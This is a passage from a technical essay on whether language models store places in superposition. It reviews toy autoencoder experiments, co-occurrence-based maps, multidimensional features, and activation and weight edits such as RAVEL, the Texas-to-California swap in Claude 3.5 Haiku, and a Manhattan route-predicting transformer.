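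To measure how much overlap comes from noise or from the sentences, we can assign the sentences to places at random and repeat the calculation. To test whether overlap follows geography, we can keep the directions, shuffle the coordinates among the places, and see how often the shuffled map matches the cosines as well as the true one does. An ordinary significance test isn't suitable because the 499,500 pairs formed by 1,000 places are far from independent. Shuffling only within countries is stricter because it tests whether distance matters beyond the similarity among places in the same country, such as British towns.

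Even an overlap that passes these tests could have several causes. Cardiff and Swansea may have similar vectors because they share features such as "in Wales", because the model stores their coordinates, or because their own directions overlap. We can use a linear map to predict each place's vector from its country, coordinates and known attributes, subtract the prediction, and measure the cosines again. Any overlap that remains is a better candidate for superposition, although patterns in the training text can also make directions overlap.

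### Ten thousand words in a few hundred dimensions

Prieto and colleagues studied this effect in a network whose features they knew. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding function words such as prepositions. Each input was a list of ones and zeros recording which of these words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues to compress each list into, for example, 200, 800 or 1,000 numbers and then rebuild it. Their main change was to use real text, in which words tend to occur together.

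The network's reading for word *i* is

ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum is the interference from other words. As Vompa pointed out, interference can help when features often occur together, and it did so here. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its reading was about 0.2 instead of 1, and words such as "December" supplied part of the rest. In 81% of the validation inputs that contained "Christmas", interference improved the reading. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" on its own, but in context its R² was above 0.5. When related words appeared without the word itself, the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal.

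Helpful interference also allows shorter vectors. Without it, a network can read 10,000 words at full strength only if the squared lengths of their directions add up to about 10,000. If the words' patterns of occurrence fitted into 1,000 dimensions, a linear network could use interference to rebuild them perfectly with a total of only 1,000. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the shorter vectors. In the experiments, words clustered by subject in a network with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

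January occurs with February and December more often than with August, and the two leading components of the month directions place the months in a circle in calendar order. No two month directions were at right angles, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so this is linear superposition. In non-linear superposition, only a decoder with a non-linearity such as a ReLU can recover the feature to the required accuracy.

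With 800 dimensions and a required R² of 0.5, they counted the 522 most frequent words as in linear superposition and another 4,073 as in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 words presumably fell short of the threshold. Each of the 522 words could have had its own dimension, so the number of recovered features exceeds the number of dimensions only when the non-linear group is included.

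Overlap also depended on how many dimensions the network had. As the researchers added dimensions, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular, while those for the first ten Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. In a smaller experiment with twelve artificial features arranged in a ring, the network reproduced the ring when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it instead arranged the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension.

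In one variant, which resembles a globe, the researchers spread features evenly over a sphere, picked a random point for each input, and made features near that point more likely to be active. With their settings, a feature at the chosen point was active about 95% of the time and one on the opposite side less than 0.1%. In two or three dimensions, the ReLU network's features overlapped in much the same pattern as a linear network's, so the overlaps reflected the features' positions on the sphere. With more dimensions, the pattern broke up into a few scattered overlaps. A map can therefore arise just from compressing features that occur together, even though no feature represents a coordinate.

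### What this predicts for neighbouring cities

The formula for a word's reading gives a rough prediction for real cities, although Prieto and colleagues don't make this calculation. Suppose the directions for Cardiff and Swansea each have a squared length of *a*, and their dot product is *g*. Texts mention the two cities equally often, and the correlation between the mentions is ρ. Ignoring the ReLU and all other features, the squared error is smallest when

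g = (1 − a)ρ

which gives a cosine similarity of (1 − a)ρ/a. If the network has room to represent both cities at full strength, *a* is 1 and the best overlap is zero. If *a* is 0.5 and ρ is 0.3, the best dot product is 0.15 and the cosine similarity is 0.3. A text that mentions only Cardiff then gives readings of 0.5 for Cardiff and 0.15 for Swansea, and a text that mentions both gives 0.65 for each. Mentions of Cardiff and Osaka are almost unrelated, so their directions should be close to perpendicular.

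We should therefore expect the directions for neighbouring cities to overlap because texts mention the cities together, and the overlap should be greatest for places that the model represents weakly. Overlap should also depend more on how often texts mention two places together than on the distance between them. London and New York would overlap more than their distance suggests, and two villages on opposite sides of a closed border would overlap less. A model that stored only coordinates would show neither deviation. Prieto and colleagues similarly propose checking whether a geometric pattern matches how often features are active together. Co-occurrence can't explain the map in their network for compass directions.

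A place can have a sensible position on such a map even if the model represents it inaccurately. In the word experiments, words with an R² below 0.3 still fell into the right clusters, because the network reconstructed them mostly from directions they shared with related words. Similarly, a Welsh village's direction could lie among those of other Welsh villages even though the model can barely distinguish it from them.

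### Maps from co-occurrence alone

Karkada and colleagues start their derivation of geographic maps from static word embeddings, whose training makes the dot product of two word vectors approximately equal to

log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. The logarithm is zero if the words occur together only as often as they would by chance. Karkada and colleagues assume that, for place names, the logarithm depends only on the distance between the places. This assumption is enough to determine how the vectors are arranged.

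In a hypothetical example, four towns are evenly spaced around a lake. Each town's direction has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the direction of each neighbouring town and 0.25 with that of the town opposite. Principal component analysis of the matrix of these dot products gives four patterns.

| Values for the four towns in order | Strength |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.25 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.75 |
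| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0.75 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.25 |

Subtracting the average vector removes the top pattern. The two patterns with a strength of 0.75 account for 86% of what remains, and together they put the towns on a circle in the right order. The weakest pattern alternates from town to town.

The same happens with more places. The components are waves across the map, and slow waves are stronger than fast ones. For places along a line whose co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance, the amplitude of a wave is

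√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

where *k* is higher for faster waves and σ is the distance over which co-occurrence falls to 37%. A linear probe can add up such waves to approximate latitude. Karkada and colleagues prove a bound on the probe's squared error that shrinks roughly as r^(−1/D) when the probe uses *r* components for places in *D* dimensions. By that bound, halving the error takes about twice as many components on a line and four times as many on a map.

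### The United States in Gemma 2 2B

For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers set the dot products to

10 exp(−d/20)

where *d* is roughly the distance in degrees between the centres of two states. The factor of 10 affects only the scale. For Washington and Maine, on opposite coasts, *d* is about 45, so their dot product is about a tenth of a state's dot product with itself. Since the country is wider than it is tall, we would expect the strongest pattern to contrast east with west. The states don't form a regular grid, so the researchers calculated the patterns numerically and found slow variations across the map.

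Karkada and colleagues compared these patterns with three sets of real vectors: word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, vectors from a model that represents whole texts, and activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. For the last two, the prompts were "The location of the US state" followed by the state's name. They report good agreement in all three cases. They judged the match and chose the values 10 and 20 by eye, although they say that other values give qualitatively similar patterns. The result supports the general account, but a comparison with a shuffled map would be needed to show how surprising the agreement is.

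They also left out Gemma's strongest pattern because it reflected how the model splits names into tokens. The pattern was high for states with two-token names, such as New York, West Virginia and North Dakota. This makes it more plausible that label length explains the dimensions of Mistral-7B that were high for both New York State and Northern Ireland.

Real texts also don't fully fit the assumption that only distance matters. In the same researchers' data on historical years, the two world wars distort the curve because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them. Borders and languages could similarly distort a map.

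### What survives without direct co-occurrence

The geometry may not come only from texts that mention two places together. Karkada and colleagues tested this idea with months. They changed the statistics so that every pair of months co-occurred exactly as often as expected by chance, then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the original co-occurrences.

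This happens because many other words also depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, while number words such as "one" and "seventeen" were not. In the theory, the seasonal pattern gets stronger with the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely affects it.

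Karkada and colleagues suggest that the argument extends to geography, though they ran this experiment only on months. If it does, the directions for Cardiff and Swansea would overlap even if no text mentioned both, because both occur with words like "Welsh" and "Severn". The test proposed above would therefore have to account for the words that occur with both cities, as well as how often texts mention the cities together. Cosine similarities from static word embeddings would be a better comparison, since they summarise both kinds of co-occurrence.

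The two theories make different predictions for a model with plenty of dimensions. In the experiments of Prieto and colleagues, the network is trained to recover each word exactly, so overlap disappears as the number of dimensions approaches the number of words. In a word embedding, training fits dot products to co-occurrence, so related words overlap however many dimensions there are. A language model is trained to predict words from context, which resembles both tasks. Researchers could measure the overlap between neighbouring towns in models of different widths from one family. A decline with width would suggest that overlap comes from a shortage of dimensions. But wider models also store more information about individual towns, which could also reduce the overlap.

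### Places as points on a curved surface

So far, each city has counted as a feature. An alternative is that the feature is location itself, which takes several dimensions, and that cities are points on a curved surface within them. Engels and colleagues described circular features for the days of the week and the months in language models, and Alexander Modell and two co-authors argued in 2025 that features can form curved shapes more generally. Dalili and Mahdavi write the activation vector as

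h = V₁z₁ + V₂z₂ + … + noise

Each matrix Vᵢ holds the directions of one multidimensional feature, and zᵢ is a short list of coordinates instead of a single value. Only a few features are active at once, and the subspaces of different features are nearly perpendicular.

Superposition is still possible on this view, but it occurs between subjects. If every subject took up 33 dimensions, as geography roughly does in GPT-2, a 768-dimensional space would have room for only 23 perpendicular subjects.

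A two-dimensional surface can bend through many dimensions, which helps to separate neighbouring places. On a plain globe with three coordinates, the vectors for Cardiff and Swansea have a cosine similarity of 0.99996. If similarity fell off as it does in the model of the US states, it would be about 0.975, and the squared distance between the two vectors would be several hundred times larger. If it fell off within a few kilometres, the vectors for nearly all towns would be perpendicular to each other, and the surface would need about as many dimensions as there are towns, which would make it a presence code. The two readings therefore differ by degree, and it is useful to measure how quickly similarity declines with distance.

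Dalili and Mahdavi built an autoencoder for multidimensional features. It replaces single latents with groups of latents that activate together, so one group can represent a subspace. They also proved a general version of the slicing problem from the previous section. For example, if a feature fills three dimensions, an ordinary autoencoder limited to one latent per input needs about four times as many latents each time we halve the permitted error.

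The researchers used 4,096 groups of eight latents on layer 8 of Mistral-7B, with about ten groups active per token. They searched for the group that best separated place names from other words, and found one that responds to cities, countries and continents, such as "Chicago", "France" and "Europe". When they applied it to a list of 3,552 cities with their countries and continents, cities and countries fell into different regions of the group's space. This shows that the group distinguishes between kinds of place, but not that it arranges cities by location.

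Eight dimensions can't hold 3,552 nearly perpendicular directions, because by the formula given earlier, the root-mean-square overlap would be at least 0.35. So if the group contains most of what the model represents about cities, their directions must lie on a low-dimensional surface or interfere heavily. But the researchers fixed the group's width at eight in advance, and other groups may hold the information that distinguishes one city from another.

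A comparison on GPT-2 gives some support for grouping. The researchers chose units that detect a family of concepts, such as countries or US cities, and tested whether the same units also identify the specific member. With at most six decoder directions per family, the grouped autoencoder was right 86.2% of the time, averaged over ten families, while the best ordinary autoencoder reached 68.9%. With 24 directions, the scores were closer, at 94.8% and 86.7%. Each family had at most 16 members, so the test doesn't show that one group could identify thousands of towns. The grouped autoencoder also preserved the model's predictions slightly less well.

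For another version of the GPT-2 autoencoder, the researchers measured overlap between the 500 most active groups. For each pair, they took the largest cosine between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The median was 0.131, and only 0.16% of pairs exceeded 0.5. Two random six-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would have a largest cosine of roughly 0.15, so most groups are about as close to perpendicular as chance would make them. If the groups are real features with at least two dimensions each, they need at least 1,000 dimensions, more than the 768 available, which would be superposition between subjects. As with ordinary autoencoders, though, the researchers chose the number of groups.

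### Observations that separate the two readings

Much of the evidence on geography fits both readings, as the table shows.

| Observation | Separate, overlapping place directions | Points on one curved surface |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring places have similar vectors | Expected if they occur in similar texts | Expected |
| The leading components form a map | Expected when dimensions are scarce | Expected |
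| A probe reads coordinates of held-out places | Expected if overlap follows geography | Expected |
| More places take up more dimensions | Yes, until the space is full | Only up to a limit |
| Each town keeps a direction of its own after we remove smooth functions of position | Yes | No |
| One vector contains both Cardiff and Lima | Both remain readable | With few dimensions, a place in between scores highest |

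The last row is easiest to see on a plain globe. The sum of the vectors for Cardiff and Lima points to the middle of the Atlantic, so a readout would score a location there higher than either city. A surface that bends through many dimensions could keep the two cities distinguishable in the sum, so this observation mainly rules out simple coordinates.

It is more informative to measure how the number of dimensions grows as places are added. Researchers could take 100, 1,000 and 10,000 places from the same region and count the components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance each time. They should set that share well above 90%, because a strong map can account for most of the variance, and a lower threshold could then miss thousands of weak town directions. If the count levels off at a few dozen, the model is unlikely to have a separate direction for every town.

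To look for those weak directions, researchers could remove every smooth function of position from the activation vectors, along with the effect of country. They would then estimate what remains for Swansea separately from each half of the sentences and compare the two estimates. A high cosine similarity would mean that the vectors contain a stable component specific to Swansea. This component could just reflect the spelling of the name, so the sentences in one half should describe the city without naming it, for example as the birthplace of Dylan Thomas. A model that uses both kinds of code might pass this test and also have a curved surface.

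### Generalising to unseen locations

A model that connects places through shared position should be able to produce sensible text about a location missing from its training data. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested this by tuning three open models on descriptions from Airbnb listings, such as "five-minute walk from the beach". They collected over 220,000 location-description pairs for each of two cities, Los Angeles and London. They divided each city into a grid, with cells about half a kilometre across in Los Angeles and just over a kilometre in London, and held out a random 20% of the cells.

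The models received the location in different forms, including an arbitrary number for the grid cell, the coordinates as text, and a continuous encoding that gives nearby locations similar vectors. The researchers scored the generated descriptions by their similarity in meaning to those written by hosts. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Form of the location | Los Angeles, seen | Los Angeles, held out | London, seen | London, held out |
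|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid cell number | 0.539 | 0.491 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Coordinates as text | 0.559 | 0.537 | 0.578 | 0.557 |
| Continuous encoding | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.573 | 0.561 |
| Copying from the four nearest training locations | – | 0.521 | – | 0.531 |

Text coordinates worked best for locations in the training data, and the continuous encoding worked best for held-out ones. Both did better than copying descriptions from nearby locations, so the models had learned something about how descriptions vary across the city. Grid numbers did worse than copying because they contain no information about which cells are neighbours. The differences are small, but in the held-out areas the continuous encoding beat text coordinates for all three models in both cities.

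Chu and colleagues also grouped the models' activation vectors into clusters and mapped them. The clusters formed more contiguous regions with the continuous encoding than with text coordinates. They take this as evidence that the models organise geographic knowledge as a continuous field. But the encoding already gives neighbouring locations similar inputs, so even an untrained network would probably produce fairly contiguous clusters. Running the same analysis on a model with random weights would show how much the tuning added.

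The experiment is also weak evidence about what models learn from ordinary text, because the researchers supplied the position in the input. To test stored knowledge, they would have to give the model place names instead. They could fine-tune a model on an invented fact about some Welsh towns, such as a made-up local word for bread, and check whether it extends the fact to other Welsh towns but not to towns in Peru. That result would show that the Welsh towns share features or have overlapping directions, but it would not distinguish a curved surface from superposition.

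## Changing place features and looking for interference

The cosine between the directions for Cardiff and Swansea measures how much they overlap, but not whether the overlap ever affects an answer. To find out, researchers edit an activation vector while the model processes a text and see how the output changes. This is the strongest test of superposition because the theory predicts that changing the feature for one place should disturb the model's information about other places in proportion to how much their features overlap with it.

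### Predicting side effects

Suppose a later layer reads Swansea by taking the dot product of the activation vector with Swansea's direction, W_S. If we add Cardiff's direction, W_C, with a strength of δ, the reading for Swansea changes by

δ(W_C · W_S)

With unit vectors and an edit strength of 2, a cosine similarity of 0.3 raises the reading by 0.6. A similarity of 0.016, which is typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, raises it by only about 0.03. Researchers can therefore predict how one edit will change the reading for every other place, and plot the side effects against the cosine similarities. The model's answers may match these predictions less closely than the readings do, because an activation function can remove weak false signals, as the ReLU did in the toy model.

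Even a side effect of the predicted size could come from features the two places share rather than from superposition. A direction estimated from sentences about Cardiff also contains "in Wales", so adding it strengthens a feature that Swansea has too. Researchers should therefore remove shared features from the directions before editing, as they would before measuring cosines. If answers about Swansea still change in proportion to the remaining overlap, shared features are a much less likely explanation.

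The experiment needs questions that the model answers correctly before the edit. Researchers choose a layer and a token, usually the last token of the place name, edit the vector there and let the remaining layers run as usual. They also need controls:

- An edit of the same length in a random direction, because any large enough push can spoil an answer. A random direction mostly misses the dimensions that hold place information, so a random direction within those dimensions is a stricter control.
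- An edit of the same length with the direction of an unrelated place. This shows how much of the effect comes from adding any place at all.
- The same edit at several strengths, because some effects may appear only at extreme ones, like the ten-fold amplification of the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

An interchange intervention replaces part of the activation vector with the corresponding part from another input. This avoids extreme values because each part has a value that the model actually produces.

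### Changing one fact about a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used interchange interventions to test whether one fact about a city can change while the others stay the same. Their benchmark covers 3,552 cities and six attributes: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. They tested Llama-2-7B on 800 of the cities, using questions that it answered correctly 97% of the time on average.

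To change the continent of Paris, for example, they run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and on "Tokyo is a large city", and take the activation vectors at the two names. They then compute

h′ = h_Paris + P(h_Tokyo − h_Paris)

where P is a projection that keeps only the subspace chosen for "continent". If the edit works, the model answers "Asia" but still gives French as the language, as in the city-editing test described earlier.

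The table shows how often the edits succeeded on cities that the researchers had not used to choose the subspace. The last column is the average of the previous two.

| How the method chooses what to replace | Other attributes kept | Chosen attribute changed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components that predict the attribute | 35.2% | 42.2% | 38.7% |
| Linear probe trained to find and erase the attribute | 51.6% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
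| Sparse autoencoder latents that predict the attribute | 81.9% | 23.7% | 52.8% |
| Single dimensions, trained to change the attribute | 52.6% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| Single dimensions, trained also to keep the others | 63.8% | 59.9% | 61.8% |
| Subspace, trained to change the attribute | 51.3% | 73.0% | 62.1% |
| Subspace, trained also to keep the others | 89.8% | 57.1% | 73.4% |

An edit that does nothing scores about 50% on average, so the autoencoder barely improved on making no edit. The autoencoder was small by later standards, with 16,384 latents, and was trained on 100,000 sentences about cities. *SAEBench* (2025), which adapts the test to autoencoders, instead trains a mask to select which latents to transfer. The best method did much better than making no edit, but still failed to change the chosen attribute in more than 40% of cases.

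Subspaces did better than single dimensions, as we would expect in the residual stream whether or not features overlap. The best method could get high scores with subspaces that used about 4% of the vector's dimensions, or roughly 160. The dataset has 158 countries, so a subspace of that size could hold a direction for each country, all perpendicular to one another.

Some pairs of attributes, including country and language, were hard to separate with all five methods that used labelled attributes or interventions to find features. This need not be due to superposition, because if a model infers the language from the country, changing the country should also change the language. Average scores can hide such failures. When the best method changed the country, the other five attributes stayed the same 82.7% of the time on average, but the language could still have changed in as many as 86% of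 cases.

Latitude and longitude were also hard to separate, which is more surprising because they are only weakly correlated. If each coordinate had its own direction, editing one should not change the other. Llama-2-7B may instead produce both numbers from a feature for the city itself, as a presence code would allow, or the two answers may share whatever the model uses to write numbers.

Later versions of the benchmark improve its design more than they widen its scope. *MIB* (2025) tests country, continent and language, and balances the prompts so that half the edits should change the answer and half should not. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) covers only country and continent. Because GPT-2 small is a weak model, the prompts included five worked examples, and filtering left 40 cities. Those cities give 1,600 interventions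 for each attribute, but the model's 768 dimensions could easily fit a perpendicular direction for each city.

All these tests measure side effects on the same city's other attributes. Superposition among places should cause side effects on other cities, which the scores don't measure.

### Replacing Texas with California

Editing a place feature can also show whether the model uses it as a step in a longer computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

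The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the output of a model's neurons with a few active latents. It had 30 million latents across all layers. They traced which latents affected which others and grouped those with related meanings. The resulting graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also contained a shortcut that skipped Texas.

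The graph describes the transcoder, not Claude, so the researchers tested it on Claude by setting each group of latents to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group that promotes naming a capital. Claude then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group left the Texas group largely unchanged.

They then suppressed the Texas features and added the California features from a sentence about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento". The later step therefore uses whichever state it receives, so Claude can't have answered only by memorising that Dallas goes with Austin. This resembles composition, with separate features for the state and the relation.

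Some replacements that were not American states also worked but needed stronger edits. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that those features fit less naturally into this computation. They also warn that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes.

The swap is good evidence that Claude uses a Texas feature, but the correct answer, "Sacramento", doesn't measure interference. To measure it, researchers could add the California latents at low strength to sentences about other states, then compare the resulting changes with how much those latents overlap with each state's. A larger effect on Nevada than on Ohio would be evidence of interference only if it remained after removing shared features such as "in the western United States".

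### Side effects of editing stored facts

An interchange intervention lasts for only one input, whereas knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that the new answer persists. Editing often damages other answers. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived the size of this damage for a common family of editing methods.

These methods treat the weights after a layer's neurons as a lookup table. The neurons produce a vector *k* for a subject such as Cardiff, and the weight matrix W turns it into an output Wk. To make the output for subject *e* equal to a new vector vₑ, the methods make the smallest change to W that also preserves other stored outputs as well as possible. The output for another subject *j* then changes by

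p(kₑ, kⱼ)(vₑ − Wkₑ)

where

p(kₑ, kⱼ) = kₑᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ

The matrix C records how neuron activations vary together over many inputs. The quantity *p* measures overlap after correcting for this common variation. If we edit Cardiff's country and *p* is 0.3 for Swansea, Swansea's output moves by 30% of the change we made to Cardiff's. If *p* is zero, it doesn't move. These side effects add up, which would explain why models can become unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits.

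Hu and colleagues measured *p* between 128 subjects in eleven models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Most values were close to zero and a few were large. The values clustered more tightly around zero in larger models. The researchers conclude that superposition of stored knowledge is universal in language models and causes repeated editing to fail.

The formula for side effects is exact for one layer, but the measurements don't establish the conclusion about superposition. These models have thousands of neurons per layer, so 128 vectors could all be perpendicular, and non-zero overlaps don't imply a shortage of dimensions. Each *k* is also the whole pattern of neuron activity for a subject, so two of these vectors can overlap because of what their subjects share.

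In their most striking example, *p* was above 0.95 in the first layer of four models for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. An edit that changes one man's native language to French also changes the other's. In GPT-J, *p* was 1.00 for this pair and for the pair "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1".

This is probably because both operating systems' names end in the same token, "1", and these editing methods usually take *k* at the last token of the name. GPT-J's first-layer neurons receive only the current token's vector, so their activity would be identical for the two names. Northampton and Southampton could be inseparable in that layer for the same reason, even if later layers store them in perpendicular directions.

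### A map of Manhattan inside a transformer

A language model contains so many other features that it is hard to tell whether a side effect comes from overlap between places. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas avoided this problem in *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026) by studying a transformer trained only on routes through Manhattan. It uses the GPT-2 XL architecture, with 48 layers and 1,600 dimensions. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "N, NW, N, E", and the model learns to predict the next turn.

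Vafa and colleagues had trained the model in 2024 and concluded that it was very far from recovering the true street map. It made legal turns 99% of the time on routes that resembled its training data. But the map they reconstructed from its outputs contained many impossible streets, and forced detours often caused the model to make errors. Beckmann and his co-authors asked whether the model's internal map was wrong, or whether the map was good and the model sometimes lost track of its position.

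They averaged the activation vectors for each intersection and subtracted the overall average, as we might for a city. To decode the current position on a new ride, they looked for the intersection whose average was closest to the current activation vector. At layer 18, this method was right 99.7% of the time. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, it was right on at least nine visits out of ten.

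To test whether the model uses these vectors, they made what they call a teleportation edit. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the same goal but in different directions. When the taxi reached X, they subtracted X's vector and added T's at layer 11, both at 1.5 times their normal length. If the model now treats T as the taxi's position, its next move should be the one that leads from T to the goal.

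| Edit, on 200 test cases | Model chose the move from T to the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Vectors of random intersections | 8% |
| Vectors of X and T | 93% |

Over a larger set of 4,202 intersections, the edit worked at least once for 99.3% of them and in more than half the cases for 94.0%. Edits using directions from a linear probe worked at most 59% of the time, even though the probe decoded positions with 98% accuracy, so a direction that works for decoding does not always work for editing.

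The model also represents how the streets connect. The researchers injected one intersection's vector, gave the model a turn to make, and measured which other intersection's vector became more active. The correct next intersection ranked first among 4,516 candidates for 76.6% of the streets tested.

### Overlap between intersections

The 4,516 vectors overlap much more than random ones. Their average absolute cosine similarity is 0.073, compared with 0.020 for random directions in 1,600 dimensions. The angle between an intersection's vector and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees, while for random directions it would be about 85. Of the model's 1,600 dimensions, 244 hold 90% of the variance.

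Vectors tended to overlap more when their intersections had the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves. For 91% of intersections, the vector was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. Each average included the vector being tested, which inflates this figure slightly. Closeness on the map had a weaker effect. Among intersections with the same legal moves, the closest fifth of pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, and the farthest fifth had 0.21.

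This arrangement limits the damage from errors. If the model confuses two intersections that both allow only north and east, its next turn will still be legal. The vectors for the last few positions can then help it recover its true location.

A shortage of dimensions does not explain the overlap well. Another model trained on random walks had only 384 dimensions, less than a quarter as many, but almost the same overlap. Its nearest neighbours were 47 degrees apart on average, and 210 dimensions accounted for 90% of the variance. It also lost its place less often, though it had trained on six times as much data.

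### How the model loses its place

The failures mostly occur on long rides. The median distance between origin and destination was 32 moves in the test routes, compared with 9 in the training data. Late in a long ride, the signal for the true intersection can weaken while other activity in the position dimensions grows.

Overlap makes this more dangerous. Let *w* be the activation vector's dot product with the true intersection's direction, and *c* the cosine similarity between that direction and a wrong one. The wrong intersection reads higher than the true one if the other activity along its separate part exceeds

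w√((1 − c)/(1 + c))

In mild errors from which the model recovered, the median *w* was 360 and the median *c* was 0.65, which gives a threshold of 166. For a perpendicular direction, the threshold would be 360. The other activity typically had a strength of 56, so an overlapping intersection could win if that activity reached about three times its usual strength, while an unrelated one would need more than six times.

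The model made an illegal move on 8.5% of the test rides. The researchers sorted 1,681 of these moves by type and tried to repair each one by editing the vector just before the error. The last column shows how much of the probability of illegal moves disappeared when they removed everything in the position dimensions except the signal for the true intersection.

| Type of failure | Share | What happens | Illegal probability removed |
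|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | A partly overlapping wrong intersection becomes the most active | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection stays the most active, but others promote illegal moves | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | A nearly unrelated intersection becomes the most active | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | A signal to stop the ride appears and the whole vector grows | 74% |

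Most of the remaining 6% were unlucky draws, in which the model gave illegal moves almost no probability but happened to pick one.

In fatal slips, removing only the strongest wrong direction cut the illegal probability by 55%, and strengthening the true signal cut it by 56%. In full corruption, the same repairs cut it by 34% and 75%, respectively. The researchers compared these repairs with random edits of the same size within the position dimensions. In a separate test with forced detours, such random edits cut the illegal probability by at most 9%.

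They also caused errors deliberately. In 400 cases where the model knew its position, they added the direction of a wrong intersection that was already slightly active. At the three strengths they tried, the model's preferred move became illegal in 18%, 42% and 48% of cases. Each of these moves would have been legal at the added intersection. Adding random directions produced illegal moves in at most 12% of cases.

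These experiments show that activity along one intersection's direction can produce the wrong behaviour at another. The evidence that interference caused the failures is stronger for some than for others. The researchers say that full corruption goes beyond superposition, since the wrong intersection's direction hardly overlaps the true one's. Fatal and silent slips together make up about half of the illegal moves. Interference, as defined earlier, also requires another active feature to produce the false signal, but much of the extra activity varied from visit to visit and spread across the map, and the researchers call it noise without identifying all its sources.

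### The dispute over the map

These results largely reconcile the two assessments of the random-walk model. Vafa and colleagues judged the map by the routes the model produced, which do contain impossible streets. Beckmann and colleagues found that the internal map is accurate but that the model sometimes loses its position on it.

One of the original tests checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after two routes that ended at the same intersection. In 146 pairs that the new study examined, the model had the correct position at the end of both routes, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures occurred later, on the long continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed but moved the goal farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

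As a final check, they added the true intersection's vector after every move. The share of test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The internal map could therefore support better navigation, but correcting the position did not prevent every failure.

The defence does not apply to every model in the original study. The researchers could reliably decode only 12.7% of intersections in a model trained on shortest routes, and 17.1% in one trained on slightly varied shortest routes. Users who need dependable directions also have good reason to prefer the original test, because a model with an accurate internal map can still direct them down a street that doesn't exist.

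### Whether there are 4,516 features

If each intersection has its own feature, the model has 4,516 features in 1,600 dimensions and meets the definition of superposition. But the researchers obtained 4,516 vectors because they computed one average for each of 4,516 labels. If a model stored only latitude and longitude, in two perpendicular directions, the same procedure would also produce 4,516 overlapping vectors.

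Accurate decoding shows only that the vectors differ. The teleportation edit shows that the model uses them, but it would also work if the vectors were combinations of shared features. Moving the taxi from X to T might just change its coordinates and its set of legal moves. The control with random intersections doesn't rule this out, because those vectors would contain the wrong coordinates. Dalili and Mahdavi changed which month Mistral-7B predicted by moving its activation vectors to other points on a ring, even though the twelve months were points on one shared, multidimensional feature.

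Good evidence suggests that the intersections share features. Linear probes can predict the coordinates of held-out intersections, and they can predict the legal moves from them almost perfectly. Another probe predicted the next intersection correctly for 89.2% of moves from held-out intersections. If the intersections had 4,516 unrelated directions, this would be impossible unless the activation vector already contained the next intersection's direction.

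Changes in the vectors during training also suggest shared features. The researchers measured the vectors in the 384-dimensional model at twelve points during training. After 3,000 updates, the model had the correct set of legal moves for 98% of intersections, but the researchers could reliably decode only 22% of positions. The vectors seem to have first represented legal moves and acquired more specific information later.

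But coordinates and legal moves are probably not enough. The coordinate probe's R² of 0.988 leaves an error of about 11% of a standard deviation, which is roughly half a kilometre, or about six short blocks, on an island about 20 kilometres long. The model must have more precise information to identify the correct intersection 99.7% of the time.

This information could still come from shared features. Manhattan has about a dozen avenues and more than 200 numbered streets. A model could represent most intersections as the sum of one avenue direction and one street direction, which would take fewer than 244 perpendicular dimensions. The avenue or street would also determine many of the one-way rules. Such a model would have thousands of overlapping intersection vectors but no superposition among the avenue and street features. This is only a hypothesis, but it is compatible with the number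 of dimensions.

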